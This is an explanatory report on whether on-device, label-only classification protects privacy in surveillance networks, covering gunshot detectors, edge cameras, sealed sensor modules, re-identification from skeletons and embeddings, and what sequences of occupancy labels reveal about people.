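# On-Device Classification as a Privacy Safeguard in AI Surveillance Networks

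## What label-only surveillance is and why it is proposed

Label-only surveillance is monitoring in which the sensor analyses what it picks up and sends out a short result, called a label, instead of the recording. A microphone on a lamp post can run day and night and send the police only an occasional label such as "gunshot, 02:14", and a camera can send labels such as "three people". The labels are produced by a classifier, which is software, now usually a small neural network, that has learned from examples to sort sounds or images into categories. On-device classification means running the classifier inside the sensor or in hardware attached to it. Raw data is the sound or picture as the sensor captures it, before any analysis. A label-only system is one whose designers intend labels to leave the device and raw data to stay on it. The operator is whoever runs the sensors and receives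 their output, such as a city, a police force, a school or a company.

Label-only surveillance is attractive because a microphone that can pick up a gunshot may also pick up an argument happening at the same time, and the police only need to know about the gunshot.

### From the microphone to the patrol car

Six steps separate the bang from the police response: capture, classification, deletion, transmission, receipt and action. *A Distributed Microphone Network for Real-Time Gunshot Detection and Localization* (Wang, Mukhopadhyay and Alouini, 2026) describes a system for catching poachers in wildlife reserves that shows how the device's part can work. Each unit has six microphones, and each microphone takes 48,000 two-byte samples a second, or 96,000 bytes of raw data. A simple loudness test screens out most of it. When a sudden loud sound gets through, the unit passes the audio to a neural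 network that classifies it as "gunshot" or "other". If the result is "other", the unit goes back to monitoring. If it is "gunshot", the unit calculates the tiny differences in when the sound reached its six microphones and radios these, at most five numbers, to a gateway, where a computer combines them with figures from other units to locate the shot.

Wang and colleagues turned to on-device classification to save energy, bandwidth and money, not to protect privacy. An operator who classifies audio on the device is therefore not necessarily giving anything up for the public's sake, and the choice is not evidence that anyone has promised to erase the audio.

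Labels can also be wrong. In the final test, on 138 gunshots and 140 other sounds, the system caught 113 of the gunshots and reported 17 of the other sounds as gunshots, a false-positive rate of 12 per cent. The share of alerts that are false also depends on how often similar sounds occur in the neighbourhood. If a street had ten fireworks and backfiring cars for every gunshot, the same error rates would make about six alerts in ten false.

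The later steps are easiest to follow in *ShotSpotter* (2026), the New York City Police Department's policy on its street microphone network of that name. When at least three sensors detect a gunshot-like sound, they send the time, the place and a short audio snippet to a review centre, where the vendor's analysts decide whether it was gunfire or a similar sound. If they think it was gunfire, an alert appears on the department's data system. An employee at headquarters notifies the communications section, where someone creates a job by hand, and a radio dispatcher assigns it to a patrol unit. Audio leaves the sensor whenever the system suspects a shot, so ShotSpotter is not a label-only system, although the patrol officers may receive little more than a label.

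### Where the recording ends up

The simplest design sends all the audio to a server and classifies it there. At the data rate above, one microphone would send about eight gigabytes a day. The operator can use the largest classifier available, run a better one on old recordings later, and settle disputes about alerts by playing back the sound. But keeping the recordings also gives the operator an archive of what people said near the lamp post.

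An alternative is to analyse the sound on the device and keep the recordings there for a while. ShotSpotter is the nearest large example, though it is a hybrid. According to the City of San Francisco (2021), its sensors pick out sudden sharp sounds, and a central cloud application then locates and classifies them. An older account by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) says that a sensor at first reports only a timestamp. If the reports of three or more sensors line up, a server downloads the sound from those sensors. Every sensor also keeps a rolling recording of everything it picks up. This recording covers 30 hours according to the vendor's own privacy statement, SoundThinking's *Overview of Community Privacy Protections* (2026), and 24 hours according to the NYPD. The company told the ACLU that it keeps the recordings so that, if the system misses a gunshot, staff can retrieve the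 audio and find out what went wrong.

People disagree about how much this stored audio matters. SoundThinking says that nobody can stream live audio from the sensors, that a snippet contains only the shot and one second on either side, and that the company fights subpoenas for anything longer. It also acknowledges that police and prosecutors could once get extended audio for court cases, which it says new rules and technical controls now prevent. An outside audit in 2019 called the risk of voice surveillance "extremely low" but also found, as quoted in the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, that the technology "conceivably could be used for deliberate voice surveillance". These findings can both be right, since the first concerns how the company runs the system and the second concerns what the equipment allows. The NYPD is less careful,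 writing that the devices "cannot be used to covertly listen to conversations" but also, two pages later, that the vendor's staff may review stored audio when someone presents evidence of a missed shot.

The claim that label-only systems protect privacy rests on a design that classifies sound on the device and then erases it. The best argument for this design is that erased sound is safe from later theft, court orders and changes in policy. A police chief can change what the microphones do tomorrow but cannot recover what people said last year. Rules about access to stored recordings offer much less protection, because whoever makes the rules can relax them while the recordings still exist. Deleting recordings after 30 hours also limits the damage, but it leaves an investigator enough time to hear of an incident and ask for the audio, whereas deleting them within a few seconds does not.

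The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, makes a related case for on-device AI in general. It argues in its *TechSonar reports* (2024) that processing data where it arises fits the principles of confidentiality, data minimisation (handling no more than the task needs) and storage limitation, and ideally leaves only one copy. The EDPS adds that a device can still build a profile of its user and pass it on, for example to data brokers. Part of this case does not apply to street surveillance, because it assumes a phone or watch whose owner can refuse to let data out. A passer-by does not own the microphone on a lamp post and is not asked for permission.

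Once the audio is erased, nobody can check it for gunshots the device missed, and a person whom the police stopped after a false alert cannot hear the sound that triggered it.

### The bag and the sniffer dog

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, made the general argument for this kind of surveillance in a talk at the 2018 Effective Altruism Global conference in San Francisco. He described two bad futures. In one, governments watch people so closely that privacy disappears and authoritarian rule gradually takes hold. In the other, surveillance is too weak to stop small groups from using a new technology, perhaps engineered pathogens, to kill very large numbers of people. Garfinkel thought the trade-off between these risks was less fixed than most debate assumes, and used the example of a bag that may contain a bomb. An officer without equipment can open the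 bag and see everything else in it, or leave it shut and learn nothing. An officer with a sniffer dog learns only whether the bag contains a bomb. If the dog is always right, the officer opens only bags that contain one.

He later described this difficulty by calling information "lumpy", meaning that the fact an institution needs comes bundled with many others it does not need. A phone company has to know whom its customers call and when, and from that it can often work out who is having an affair or undergoing chemotherapy. The dog separates the needed fact from the rest, and software might do the same for many more kinds of fact and for millions of people at once.

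In the talk, Garfinkel added that software has some advantages over the dog. Engineers can measure how often a program raises a false alarm, so the public can argue about what rate is too high, which is hardly possible with the hunches of individual officers. Software is also less prone to certain abuses, such as those by staff at the US National Security Agency, who looked up their partners and former partners often enough to have a word for it, "LoveInt".

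The comparison is weaker in one respect that Garfinkel himself counted in the dog's favour. The owner of the bag can see that the officer used a dog and can hear whether it barked. Someone walking past a microphone has no idea what it has just reported. A dog also keeps no copy of the smell, and nobody can retrain it overnight by remote update. (Courts have had to rule on real dog sniffs, and some critics object to inspection by a machine however little it reports.)

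He did not think automation alone guarantees privacy, because people who no longer need to look at data may still choose to. No employee has to read a diary that someone keeps in an online document, but the company's server stores it in readable form. This is a reason to erase data rather than use the server design or store data for long on the device. He also noted that AI can infer more from small facts than people can, citing research in which a model used about 300 Facebook "likes" to predict someone's personality test results roughly as well as a spouse could. This problem is harder for label-only systems to avoid, because labels are also small facts. Overall, he judged that AI had almost certainly reduced people's privacy from institutions so far and would probably continue to do so for a while.

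### Structured transparency

Garfinkel also co-wrote a more systematic version, *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020). The paper starts from the same difficulty, which it calls the bundling problem. For example, surveillance footage that shows whether a suspect was in a certain place also shows a great deal else. The paper defines a system as having structured transparency to the extent that it enforces standards set in advance about who may know what, when they may know it, and what they may do with the knowledge. It divides the task into five parts.

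Input privacy is the ability to process information without seeing it. On-device classification aims to provide this, and Trask and colleagues list on-device analysis among the tools for it, alongside several forms of encryption. The police receive a result computed from the sound of the street, but not the sound itself. Output privacy means that the recipient should be unable to infer anything further about the input from the result. "Gunshot, 02:14" reveals little about anyone, but a month of "person present" from a sensor facing one front door reveals much more, and keeping the raw data on the device does not prevent this.

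Input verification lets the recipient confirm where information came from. A cryptographic signature can show a dispatcher that an alert came from the sensor on the corner and not from someone else on the network, but it cannot distinguish a gunshot from a recording of one played under the microphone. Output verification lets the recipient confirm how the information was processed. Here it would mean showing that the device ran only the gunshot classifier that the city approved. The fifth part, flow governance, settles who has the authority to change the arrangement. If the vendor can add "shouting" to the list of labels with a software update, residents depend on whatever rules bind the vendor.

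On-device classification by itself supplies only the first of these, and may make verification harder. Trask and colleagues note a general tension between privacy and verification. With the street microphone, for example, a person who receives an alert without audio has little means of checking it. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) also describes an "edit problem", in which a recipient cannot tell whether the holder of some information altered it before sending it. A city could appoint an inspector to listen to the raw audio and compare it with the labels, but the inspector would be one more person listening to the street and would also need oversight.

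The essay *Security without Dystopia* sketches a system against hijackings, bombs and bioterrorism in which AI searches rich data inside a secure boundary and reports only specific threats. Human investigators get a limited number of queries, each tied to a case, and can get more if there is substantial evidence of a serious threat, much as they would with a subpoena. The framework doesn't require anyone to delete the data, so investigators can go back and search it, but people's privacy then depends on how well the data is secured and on who controls access to it. That risk could be reasonable to accept when an attack might kill thousands, but it is harder to justify for a microphone used only to report gunshots.

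The framework does not address whether a label should be collected. Trask and colleagues call their tools "morally agnostic" and ask for whom an information flow is ideal. A microphone that reported only "political chant" could satisfy all five parts of the framework if it ran approved software and its signature was valid.

### Protection from whom

A person near a lamp-post sensor might want protection from an outside attacker, from the vendor, from individual employees of the vendor or the operator, from the operator as an organisation, or from courts, prosecutors and other state agencies that may ask for the data. The Policing Project (2020), the group at New York University School of Law that carried out the 2019 audit of ShotSpotter, addressed most of these in its eleven recommendations. It wanted the company to restrict which staff could access sensor audio, require a supervisor's approval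 for any download longer than a minute, and log every download. It advised against telling the police exactly where the sensors were. It also wanted the company to refuse requests for additional audio, challenge subpoenas and store much less audio. SoundThinking, ShotSpotter's vendor, says it adopted all eleven.

A device that erases its audio makes several of these rules unnecessary, because employees have no recordings to download, a subpoena for last night's sound yields nothing, and an intruder finds no archive. Erasing offers less protection against the vendor, which writes the software and could stop the erasing on its own initiative or under government pressure. An attacker who takes full control of the device may also be able to listen live through its microphone.

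The operator's position is different again, because the operator is supposed to receive the labels. The design gives the police only what the classifier reports, and rules determine what happens to that information afterwards. The NYPD allows itself to share ShotSpotter data with prosecutors and other law enforcement and city agencies, and related information with community leaders and the news media. It says that it does not share information to further immigration enforcement, but that limit is a department policy with no technical enforcement in the microphones.

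## What the device computes and what it sends out

How much an operator learns from a label-only system depends on what the classifier reports, and designers use the word "label" for very different outputs. One sensor sends a single bit when somebody enters a room, while another could send a sentence describing what that person was wearing and doing. Both manufacturers can truthfully say that the recording never leaves the device.

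### A microphone that reports breaking glass

A small device meant to detect breaking glass might measure the air pressure at its microphone 16,000 times a second and store each measurement as a two-byte number, so one second of sound takes up 32,000 bytes. The device keeps only the latest second, in a ring buffer, a fixed stretch of memory where each new sample overwrites the oldest. The figures in this example are typical of small sound classifiers.

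Several times a second, the processor turns the contents of the buffer into features, a smaller set of numbers that keeps roughly what the classifier needs. It cuts the second of audio into overlapping slices of 30 milliseconds, one starting every 20 milliseconds, and measures the energy of each slice in 40 frequency bands. The resulting 49 slices give 1,960 numbers, which form a picture with time along one side and pitch along the other. This step discards a lot of detail but does not make the sound anonymous. Speech-recognition systems commonly start from the same kind of picture, so if the device sent its features to a server, the server could recover words from them.

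The neural network takes the 1,960 numbers and returns a score for each class, perhaps 0.91 for breaking glass, 0.06 for other noise and 0.03 for speech. The program compares the score for breaking glass with a threshold, say 0.8. A lower threshold would catch more real breakages but also mistake more clinking bottles for breaking glass. The device sends a message only if the score is high enough. Either way, the microphone keeps running, and new sound overwrites the old within a second.

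The message might have five fields:

| Field | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Device | mic-0417 | The installer's settings |
| Time | 2026-12-05T02:14:07Z | The device's clock |
| Place | Mill St 12 | The installer's settings |
| Class | breaking_glass | The network |
| Confidence | 0.91 | The network |

Written as plain text in JSON, a common format for such messages, this alert takes up 115 bytes, about 1/280 of the size of the second of sound it is based on. Over a day, the microphone takes in almost 2.8 gigabytes, while ten alerts add up to just over one kilobyte. The "confidence" is the network's score, and it means a 91 per cent chance of broken glass only if somebody has checked the scores against real events and adjusted them.

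The length of the buffer probably matters more for privacy than any other number in this chain. ShotSpotter's rolling recording uses the same mechanism as the one-second buffer described here, but it holds 30 hours of audio. If the device had enough memory, a manufacturer could extend its buffer from one second to 30 hours by changing a setting.

### A camera that discards its pixels

*On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring* (Schappacher-Tilp, Kaehling and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera built on the same principle at a university of applied sciences in Graz, Austria. It runs on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, with an added chip that speeds up neural networks. The software crops and shrinks each frame to 640 by 640 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 1,228,800 bytes. A detection network then looks for 80 kinds of everyday object, such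 as people, backpacks and suitcases. It gives each object a box and a score, and the software ignores any that score below 0.25. This takes about 65 milliseconds, after which the software discards the frame.

Next, the program compares the objects in this frame with those in the previous one. It creates an event only if something has changed, such as a person entering, the last person leaving or a suitcase disappearing, and it suppresses repeats of the same event for five seconds. A sample event in the paper contains the time, the kind of event ("person_entered"), the label ("person") and a short detail ("1 person(s) entered the frame"). The event is about 130 bytes, while a single frame is over 9,000 times as large. A small language model on the same board turns the event into an alert such as "One individual has entered the monitored area," and only this alert goes out over the network.

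The event leaves out the network's score, so a coat on a hook that scores 0.26 and a person who scores 0.95 produce the same alert. The language model takes about 43 seconds to produce each alert. Its queue holds two events and the program silently drops any others, so the operator would miss most of what happened in a busy place. Schappacher-Tilp and colleagues acknowledge that the model sometimes embellishes, and suggest a fixed text template for uses that need speed. A template seems better for almost any use, since the event already contains a readable sentence.

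They also argue that the design cannot transmit pixels, because none exist by the time anything is sent. This is true of the program as written. But each frame still passes through the memory of a general-purpose computer with a network connection, and their demonstration screen shows the live picture beside the event log. Anyone able to change the program could send the picture elsewhere.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Lachner, Rausch and Dustdar designed a lamp-post camera with a similar gap, described in *A Privacy Preserving System for AI-assisted Video Analytics*. The camera sends a number with the label "peopleWithoutMasks". Each application gets a key that decrypts only the labels it is entitled to, so a traffic planner's software could not read the mask counts. This is an improvement on giving every application the same feed. However, the lamp post also contains a computer that caches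 the results and can store video "if needed".

### Sealing the classifier in

In *Machine Learning Sensors* (2022), Warden, Stewart and colleagues proposed closing this gap with hardware. In an ordinary device, raw data sits in memory that the rest of the software can usually read. To be sure that a camera is not spying, an auditor has to check all of that software, including the networking code, and the next update makes the audit out of date. A machine learning sensor is a separate module containing the camera or microphone and its own processor and classifier. It passes only the result to the rest of the product.

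Warden and colleagues' person detector has three pins. Two supply power, and the third carries a high voltage while somebody is in view. A light switch or heating system connected to the third pin can respond to people without receiving a picture. A voice-command version contains a microphone and sends a small packet naming the word it recognised, such as "on" or "stop". Neither module has Wi-Fi or any other network connection. They would also remove the ability to update the software, because a guarantee about what a sensor does is of little use if someone can change the sensor later.

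This protects against an attacker who would defeat the camera from Graz. Someone who takes over the main computer in a lamp post could read the third pin and learn that a person is nearby, but no wire carries the image. (A dishonest manufacturer could still make the pin flicker in code. A hardware limit of one change per second would leave far too little capacity for speech or video.)

A sealed module needs an extra processor, which costs money and uses power. Its general-purpose model also has to work in every product that uses it, so a detector trained on eye-level pictures may miss people when it is mounted on a ceiling and its camera captures only the tops of their heads. Conditions change over the years, and nobody can correct the model remotely. If Wang and colleagues' gunshot detector came as a sealed module, nobody could lower its false alarm rate without replacing the module on site.

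Warden and colleagues would let the manufacturer or buyer calibrate a sensor by loading new model parameters, so that a farm can have one that recognises rodents instead of people. This fits surveillance badly, because new parameters alone can turn a detector of breaking glass into a detector of shouting. They consider the risk manageable because the executable code stays the same. They suggest that calibrating during manufacture might be preferable, and for sensors in public streets that should be the only time it is allowed.

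Some chip makers have moved the classifier into the image sensor itself. Sony's IMX500 has a layer of light-sensitive pixels on top of a layer that holds a processor and memory. It can run a small neural network and output only metadata, such as the label "person" and the position of a box, so that the image never reaches the main processor. It can also output ordinary images. The camera from Graz contains this sensor, but Schappacher-Tilp and colleagues used it as a normal camera because their separate chip could run a larger network. "Metadata-only" therefore describes a setting, which protects people only as long as nobody changes it, unless the manufacturer permanently disables image output.

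### Apple's reported camera

Apple may bring the idea to a mass market. The company has announced nothing, and most public information comes from Mark Gurman, a Bloomberg journalist who covers its unreleased products. MacRumors' *Apple Planning AI Home Security Camera and Service for 2027* (2026) reports that Apple plans a home security camera and a monitoring service for 2027. Barr (2026), in *Apple's Flirtation With Surveillance Tech Could Put Its Reputation to the Test*, relays Gurman's description of sensors shaped like a lip-balm stick that people would place around the house. The sensors would work at a very low frame rate and resolution without recording video, and AI would interpret what is happening. The owner would get text updates instead of footage, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's home camera will tell you who's home without showing video footage* (2026).

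According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Apple's Reported Camera Plans Could Disrupt Home Security Market*, Bloomberg had earlier reported that Apple was developing a battery-powered camera, code-named J450, that would use facial recognition and infrared sensors to detect who is in a room, for example to play the music a particular family member likes. If this is the same product and the plans hold, some of its labels will be names. That would matter more than the resolution, because a suspicious partner would learn more from a log entry such as "Anna came home at 01:40 with someone unknown" than from a blurry clip.

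It is also unclear where the analysis would happen. Barr assumes that a hub elsewhere in the home would do it, so low-resolution images would leave the camera but stay in the house. This would protect privacy less than a sealed module, but much more than sending the images to a company's servers.

### From one bit to a sentence

The table ranks the common outputs roughly by how much the recipient can learn from them about the people in front of the sensor. The sizes are for simple uncompressed formats.

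| Output | Example | Approximate size | What the recipient gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Person present | 1 bit | Whether anyone is there |
| Class | "Dog", from a list of 80 | 7 bits | What kind of thing is there |
| Count | 3 people | 1 byte | How many are there |
| Attributes | Red coat, rucksack | A few bytes | A way to pick someone out of a group |
| Track number | Person 5127 on cameras 2, 5 and 9 | 4 bytes per sighting | A person's route |
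| Skeleton | 25 joints in three dimensions | 300 bytes per frame | Build and way of moving |
| Embedding | 512 numbers | 2,048 bytes | A way to match a face or body with other images |
| Written description | "Woman in red coat takes parcel from no. 12" | About 50 bytes | Anything the model can put into words |

The ranking doesn't follow size, since the description at the bottom takes up less space than one frame of skeleton data. The order of the last two rows is debatable. A face embedding identifies a person far more reliably than most descriptions do, but a description can reveal a quarrel or a wheelchair, and anyone can read it.

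A count such as "three people" could describe any three people, but attributes such as clothing begin to single someone out. Ten coat colours and ten trouser colours, with or without a hat and with or without a bag, give 400 combinations. That is enough to pick out most people on a railway platform but far too few for a city, and the description usually stops working when they change clothes.

A track number links sightings of the same person, though it means nothing by itself. In *Understanding Policy and Technical Aspects of AI-Enabled Smart Video Surveillance*, Rahimi Ardabili, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2023) built a system for existing cameras in places such as car parks that gives every pedestrian a number that stays the same across cameras. Its database stores this number with the time, the camera, the position of the person's bounding box, the actions recognised in the frame and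 a score for unusual behaviour. It stores no images, and Rahimi Ardabili and colleagues call the contents anonymous. They also warn that the data "might be reversible", so they send only statistics to users' phones.

The warning is more accurate than the word "anonymous", because the system has to compare two sightings to recognise that the person on camera 5 is the one from camera 2. It compares them using a feature map of each person's appearance, which is a kind of embedding. A system that outputs harmless-looking numbers across several cameras therefore needs much more revealing data to produce them, at least while it follows people.

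### Recognising people by their skeletons

In this field, a skeleton is a stick figure that software draws from the positions of a person's joints in each frame of video. It can show that someone has fallen or is throwing a punch without showing their face, skin colour or clothes, so designers often present it as the private alternative to video.

Software can identify people well from skeleton data. In *Clothes-Changing Person Re-identification Based On Skeleton Dynamics*, Joseph and Peleg (2025) used CCVID, a public collection of videos showing 226 people in two to five outfits each. They extracted 33 joints per frame and trained a network to turn about three seconds of movement into a list of numbers that is similar for the same person and different for different people. They trained it on 75 of the people and tested it on clips of the others. When the person had changed clothes, the system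 put the right person first in 92.7 per cent of searches, compared with 73.5 per cent for a standard face-recognition program.

The high figure depends on how much footage the searcher has. From a single three-second segment, without further processing, the network found the right person 54.8 per cent of the time. Combining the results from all the segments of a clip by majority vote raised this to 88.1 per cent, and a further step that compares the searches with one another accounted for the rest of the increase. A camera pointed at the same entrance every day collects many segments. Joseph and Peleg nevertheless conclude that their method "enhances privacy" because it uses less information about appearance. The method does hide what people look like, but it is designed to recognise them.

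*MIRAGE* (Carr, Che and colleagues, 2026) tested identification on NTU RGB+D 60, a set of laboratory recordings of 40 people performing everyday actions. A network trained on labelled skeletons of all 40 matched 75.4 per cent of new clips to the right person, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing. The test was fairly easy for the attacker because three cameras filmed each performance at once and the network was trained on some camera angles and tested on another, so the training data often included the same movement filmed from a different side. Everyone in the test was also one of the 40 known people, whereas a camera on a street would record many strangers. On another collection, with 100 people, the network matched 45.6 per cent of clips correctly.

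People can be identified by their movements even within a very large group. Carr and colleagues cite an earlier study that identified users of virtual-reality headsets from their head and hand movements alone, with 94 per cent accuracy among 55,541 people, after 100 seconds of motion. Headsets measure movement far more precisely than street cameras do, so the result is better evidence of how distinctive people's movements are than of how well surveillance cameras could identify them.

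### Rebuilding a face from an embedding

A face-recognition network turns a photograph into an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers arranged so that two photographs of the same person give similar lists. According to *DiffMI* (2025), many systems treat embeddings as safe to store or transmit because the numbers seem anonymous and impossible to reverse, and often leave them unencrypted.

Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, reconstructed faces from embeddings. Their attacker has a stolen embedding and can run their own photographs through the system that produced it. Using public photographs, the attacker trains a small network to convert that system's embeddings into ones that a freely available image generator can use. The generator then produces a face from the converted embedding. The researchers tested this on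 1,000 images from CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits, using only people absent from the training data. They used four other face-recognition programs to check whether the generated face and the real one matched. When the embeddings came from two ordinary recognition systems, the programs accepted an average of 77 per cent of the generated faces for one system and 84 per cent for the other.

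The same attack succeeded against four systems designed to protect privacy, at rates of 68 to 84 per cent. Most such systems obscure the photograph before the network processes it but leave the network's embedding unprotected. A camera that deletes its pixels but sends out face embeddings has the same weakness.

Two conditions helped the attackers. They set the four programs to a threshold that would let one stranger in a hundred pass, much looser than a bank would accept. The portraits were also sharp and well lit, whereas a surveillance camera may capture a face that is small and turned away. The attack would succeed less often on the street, but an operator who holds face embeddings may not need to rebuild any faces, because embeddings are designed to be compared with those of known people.

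The type of embedding strongly affects how often reconstruction succeeds. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (George, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) compared embeddings from networks built for face recognition with those from general-purpose networks such as CLIP and DINOv2, which learn to represent pictures of all kinds. Four reconstruction methods succeeded 67 to 100 per cent of the time on the face-recognition embeddings, but at most a low single-digit percentage of the time on the general-purpose ones.

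General-purpose embeddings still reveal something about identity. In a separate test on portraits from a similar celebrity collection, George and colleagues trained a simple program to decide whether two CLIP embeddings came from the same person, with a threshold that about one pair of strangers in 10,000 would pass. It recognised 19.8 per cent of the true pairs, compared with 94 per cent for face-recognition embeddings. Removing the directions in the data that vary most from person to person lowered the CLIP figure to 13.0 per cent. That is still more than a thousand times the 0.01 per cent expected by chance, although the researchers describe their method as reducing this kind of access to near chance. They work for Persona, a company that checks people's identities and would benefit if general-purpose embeddings did not count as biometric data. Their measurements still support the rule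 that a device that must send an embedding should not send one from a network trained to tell people apart, but tracking someone across cameras requires that kind of network.

### When the label is a sentence

The detector in the camera from Graz has a list of 80 classes that does not include crying, so it cannot report that someone is crying. Vision-language models have no such list. They convert an image into lists of numbers, one list for each small patch, and pass these to a language model, which writes text about them one word at a time. The output can include anything the model learned to describe in training, such as a wheelchair or a political badge, even if nobody decided in advance that the camera should look for it.

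Home cameras already come with software that describes their video in sentences. Google says that its cameras send notifications such as "dog jumps out of playpen" and that owners who ask "What happened to the vase in the living room?" get a description with matching clips. Apple's Home app now generates descriptions of recorded clips, and people can search them for an event such as a parcel delivery, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Add AI Video Descriptions and Smarter Notifications to Home App* (2026). These products also keep the video, so they are not label-only systems. But a manufacturer could delete the video, keep the sentences and advertise the result as a camera that does not record.

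The archive of sentences would in some ways be more useful for surveillance than the video. Someone looking for every visit by a man with a cane would have to watch weeks of footage or run new software on it, whereas a text search takes a moment. They could also search for things nobody had thought of when the camera produced the sentences. With a fixed list of classes, an operator who wants to know something new has to change the device, and can learn only about events after the change.

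"The device sends only text" is a nearly useless description because it doesn't specify what the text can reveal. The language model in Graz receives the event "person_entered" and no image, so its sentence contains no more information than that label, apart from anything it makes up. A vision-language model on the same board would also delete every frame and send one sentence, but it would process the pixels and could describe the person's face.

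Barr describes an even clearer example, a planned Apple Watch feature called Live Rewind, which transcribes the last 15 seconds of conversation when the wearer double-clicks. Apple promises never to save the raw audio. At an ordinary speaking pace, 15 seconds of speech is about 40 words, which takes up about 200 bytes as text and 480,000 bytes as audio recorded at the glass detector's rate. The transcript omits the voices and background noise but keeps what people said, which is usually the part they would want to protect.

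Nobody seems to have measured how often a stranger could identify people from the sentences that cameras generate. The risk must depend heavily on the model's instructions. "A person delivered a parcel" could describe any courier, but "a tall man with a grey beard and a Leeds United scarf delivered a parcel" may be enough for neighbours to identify him. A designer can instruct the model to leave out appearance, but this is a weaker safeguard than restricting the output to a list of 80 classes, because a model sometimes fails to follow its instructions and an operator can rewrite them.

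### What discarding detail costs

Simpler outputs can be less useful, which gives operators a reason to send richer ones. Rahimi Ardabili and colleagues reported a much larger loss than most. Analysing body poses instead of pixels lowered their score for detecting unusual behaviour from 97.48 to 73.72. The score is the percentage chance that the system rates a randomly chosen unusual frame as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so 50 is equivalent to guessing.

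The comparison exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by using poses. Both algorithms were tested on ShanghaiTech, a collection of campus surveillance videos, but they were trained differently. The pixel-based one was trained on videos marked as containing something unusual, while the pose-based one was trained only on normal behaviour and had to detect departures from it. Some of the gap of almost 24 points must come from this difference. It is hard to say how much would remain if both had the same training, but a method that looks only at poses cannot detect an unattended bag, which has no joints.

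Their figures for recognising actions, such as sitting down or waving, are closer together. The best pixel-based method identified 96.0 per cent of actions correctly, compared with 92.76 per cent for one pose-based method and 83.07 per cent for another. Their summary gives only the lower pose-based figure, which makes the loss of accuracy from using poses look like 13 points, when it is about three with the better method. The weaker method, a network called CTR-GCN, recognised 94.1 per cent of actions in tests by Carr and colleagues, who used the same collection but divided it differently. The set-up alone can evidently change results by ten points.

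Carr and colleagues measured how much usefulness a system loses as people become harder to identify from their skeletons, which is closer to what a designer needs to know. Their program, MIRAGE, shifts the joints in every frame to disguise the person while keeping the action recognisable. They compared it with an older program that alters each frame separately, and with one that transfers the movement to another person's skeleton. For each program, they trained new networks on the altered skeletons, one to recognise actions and one to identify the 40 people.

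| Skeletons sent out | Actions recognised | Clips matched to the right person |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 89.1% | 75.4% |
| Each frame altered separately | 88.7% | 69.4% |
| Altered by MIRAGE | 83.9% | 43.4% |
| Movement transferred to another skeleton | 55.4% | 12.2% |

The weaker option protects almost nobody, and the stronger one makes the system wrong about nearly half of all actions. MIRAGE reduces usefulness by about five points and still leaves people identifiable in more than two clips out of five, or almost half with the strongest attacker tested. Carr and colleagues say that it reduces the leak but does not anonymise. The averages also hide large differences between people. Against attackers trained only on unaltered skeletons, MIRAGE cut the average identification rate to about 10 per cent, but one attacking network still recognised the most exposed person in 43.9 per cent of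 clips.

The 83.9 per cent figure applies when the operator retrains the action classifier on altered skeletons. Without retraining, an existing classifier recognised only 37 per cent of actions. A city that wanted to add this protection to cameras it already owns would therefore have to retrain and retest its classifiers, and would probably be tempted to leave the protection switched off until it had done so.

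## What a sequence of labels reveals about people

A sensor that reports every minute whether a person is present sends 525,600 labels a year, and their pattern can show when somebody sleeps, goes to work or has company.

### How many bits it takes to find someone

Information theory limits how much any observer could learn from such a pattern. It measures information in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a sensor sends one of k labels in each interval, each report carries at most log₂(k) bits. A sensor that reports either "person" or "no person" once a minute can therefore send at most one bit per report, or 1,440 bits a day.

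It would send that much only if a person were there half the time, at unpredictable moments. If somebody is there 5 per cent of the time, most reports are a "no person" that the observer expected anyway, and the average report carries

−0.05 × log₂(0.05) − 0.95 × log₂(0.95) ≈ 0.286 bits.

That makes about 412 bits a day if each minute is independent of the one before. In practice, someone in a room at 02:14 is probably still there at 02:15. If people arrive at random and stay for ten minutes on average, the total falls to about 99 bits.

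Singling out one person among the world's 8.3 billion takes log₂(8,300,000,000), or about 33 bits. The lowest of these daily figures is three times that, but a sensor can send that many bits without identifying anyone. A coin tossed once a minute produces 1,440 bits a day that contain no information about people. Even if only one person on Earth produces a particular pattern, an observer can't name that person without finding the same pattern next to a name. The number of bits does limit how many people a device can distinguish. A device that sends one yes-or-no label a day cannot, by itself, tell more than 128 people apart in a week.

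Most of the information needed to identify a person usually comes from outside the labels. Linkage means combining records with other information to learn who they are about, and the easiest link is the sensor's address. If four people live there, the address supplies about 31 of the 33 bits needed to identify one of them, and the labels need to supply only two. If one person lives there, the address is enough to identify them.

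A small amount of information can also be enough to identify someone in a small group. Ellis and Lin, in *Access Granted, Privacy Lost*, simulated 16 users of Microsoft Teams, an office messaging program. They gave an eavesdropper only yes-or-no signals, such as whether a user was online, typing or sending a message. Identifying one user among 16 takes four bits of information, and the signals supplied an average of about 1.2. The eavesdropper's first guess was still right 54.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent for a random guess. That success rate is consistent with 1.2 bits, because someone who is 55 per cent sure of one user and cannot choose among the other 15 still lacks about 2.75 of the four bits. The eavesdropper needed a profile of each user's earlier behaviour, and real colleagues may be harder to tell apart than simulated ones.

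### One resident's week

Marta, an invented tenant, lives alone in flat 6. Her landlord has put a sensor in the ceiling of her hall, which connects the bedroom, the bathroom and the front door. The sensor reports "person" or "no person" every minute and keeps no images. Most of the 10,080 labels it sends in a week are "no person". The table shows when it reported a person.

| Day | "Person" labels from the hall |
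|---|---|
| Monday | On and off 06:40–07:31 and 17:50–22:50 |
| Tuesday | On and off 06:42–07:30 and 17:55–22:45 |
| Wednesday | On and off 06:38–07:31; 18:02–23:40, about twice as often as usual |
| Thursday | 01:20, 02:05, 03:15, 04:40; then about once an hour until 22:00 |
| Friday | 02:30, 04:10; then on and off 08:50–22:15 |
| Saturday | On and off 08:30–10:05 |
| Sunday | On and off 19:20–22:40 |

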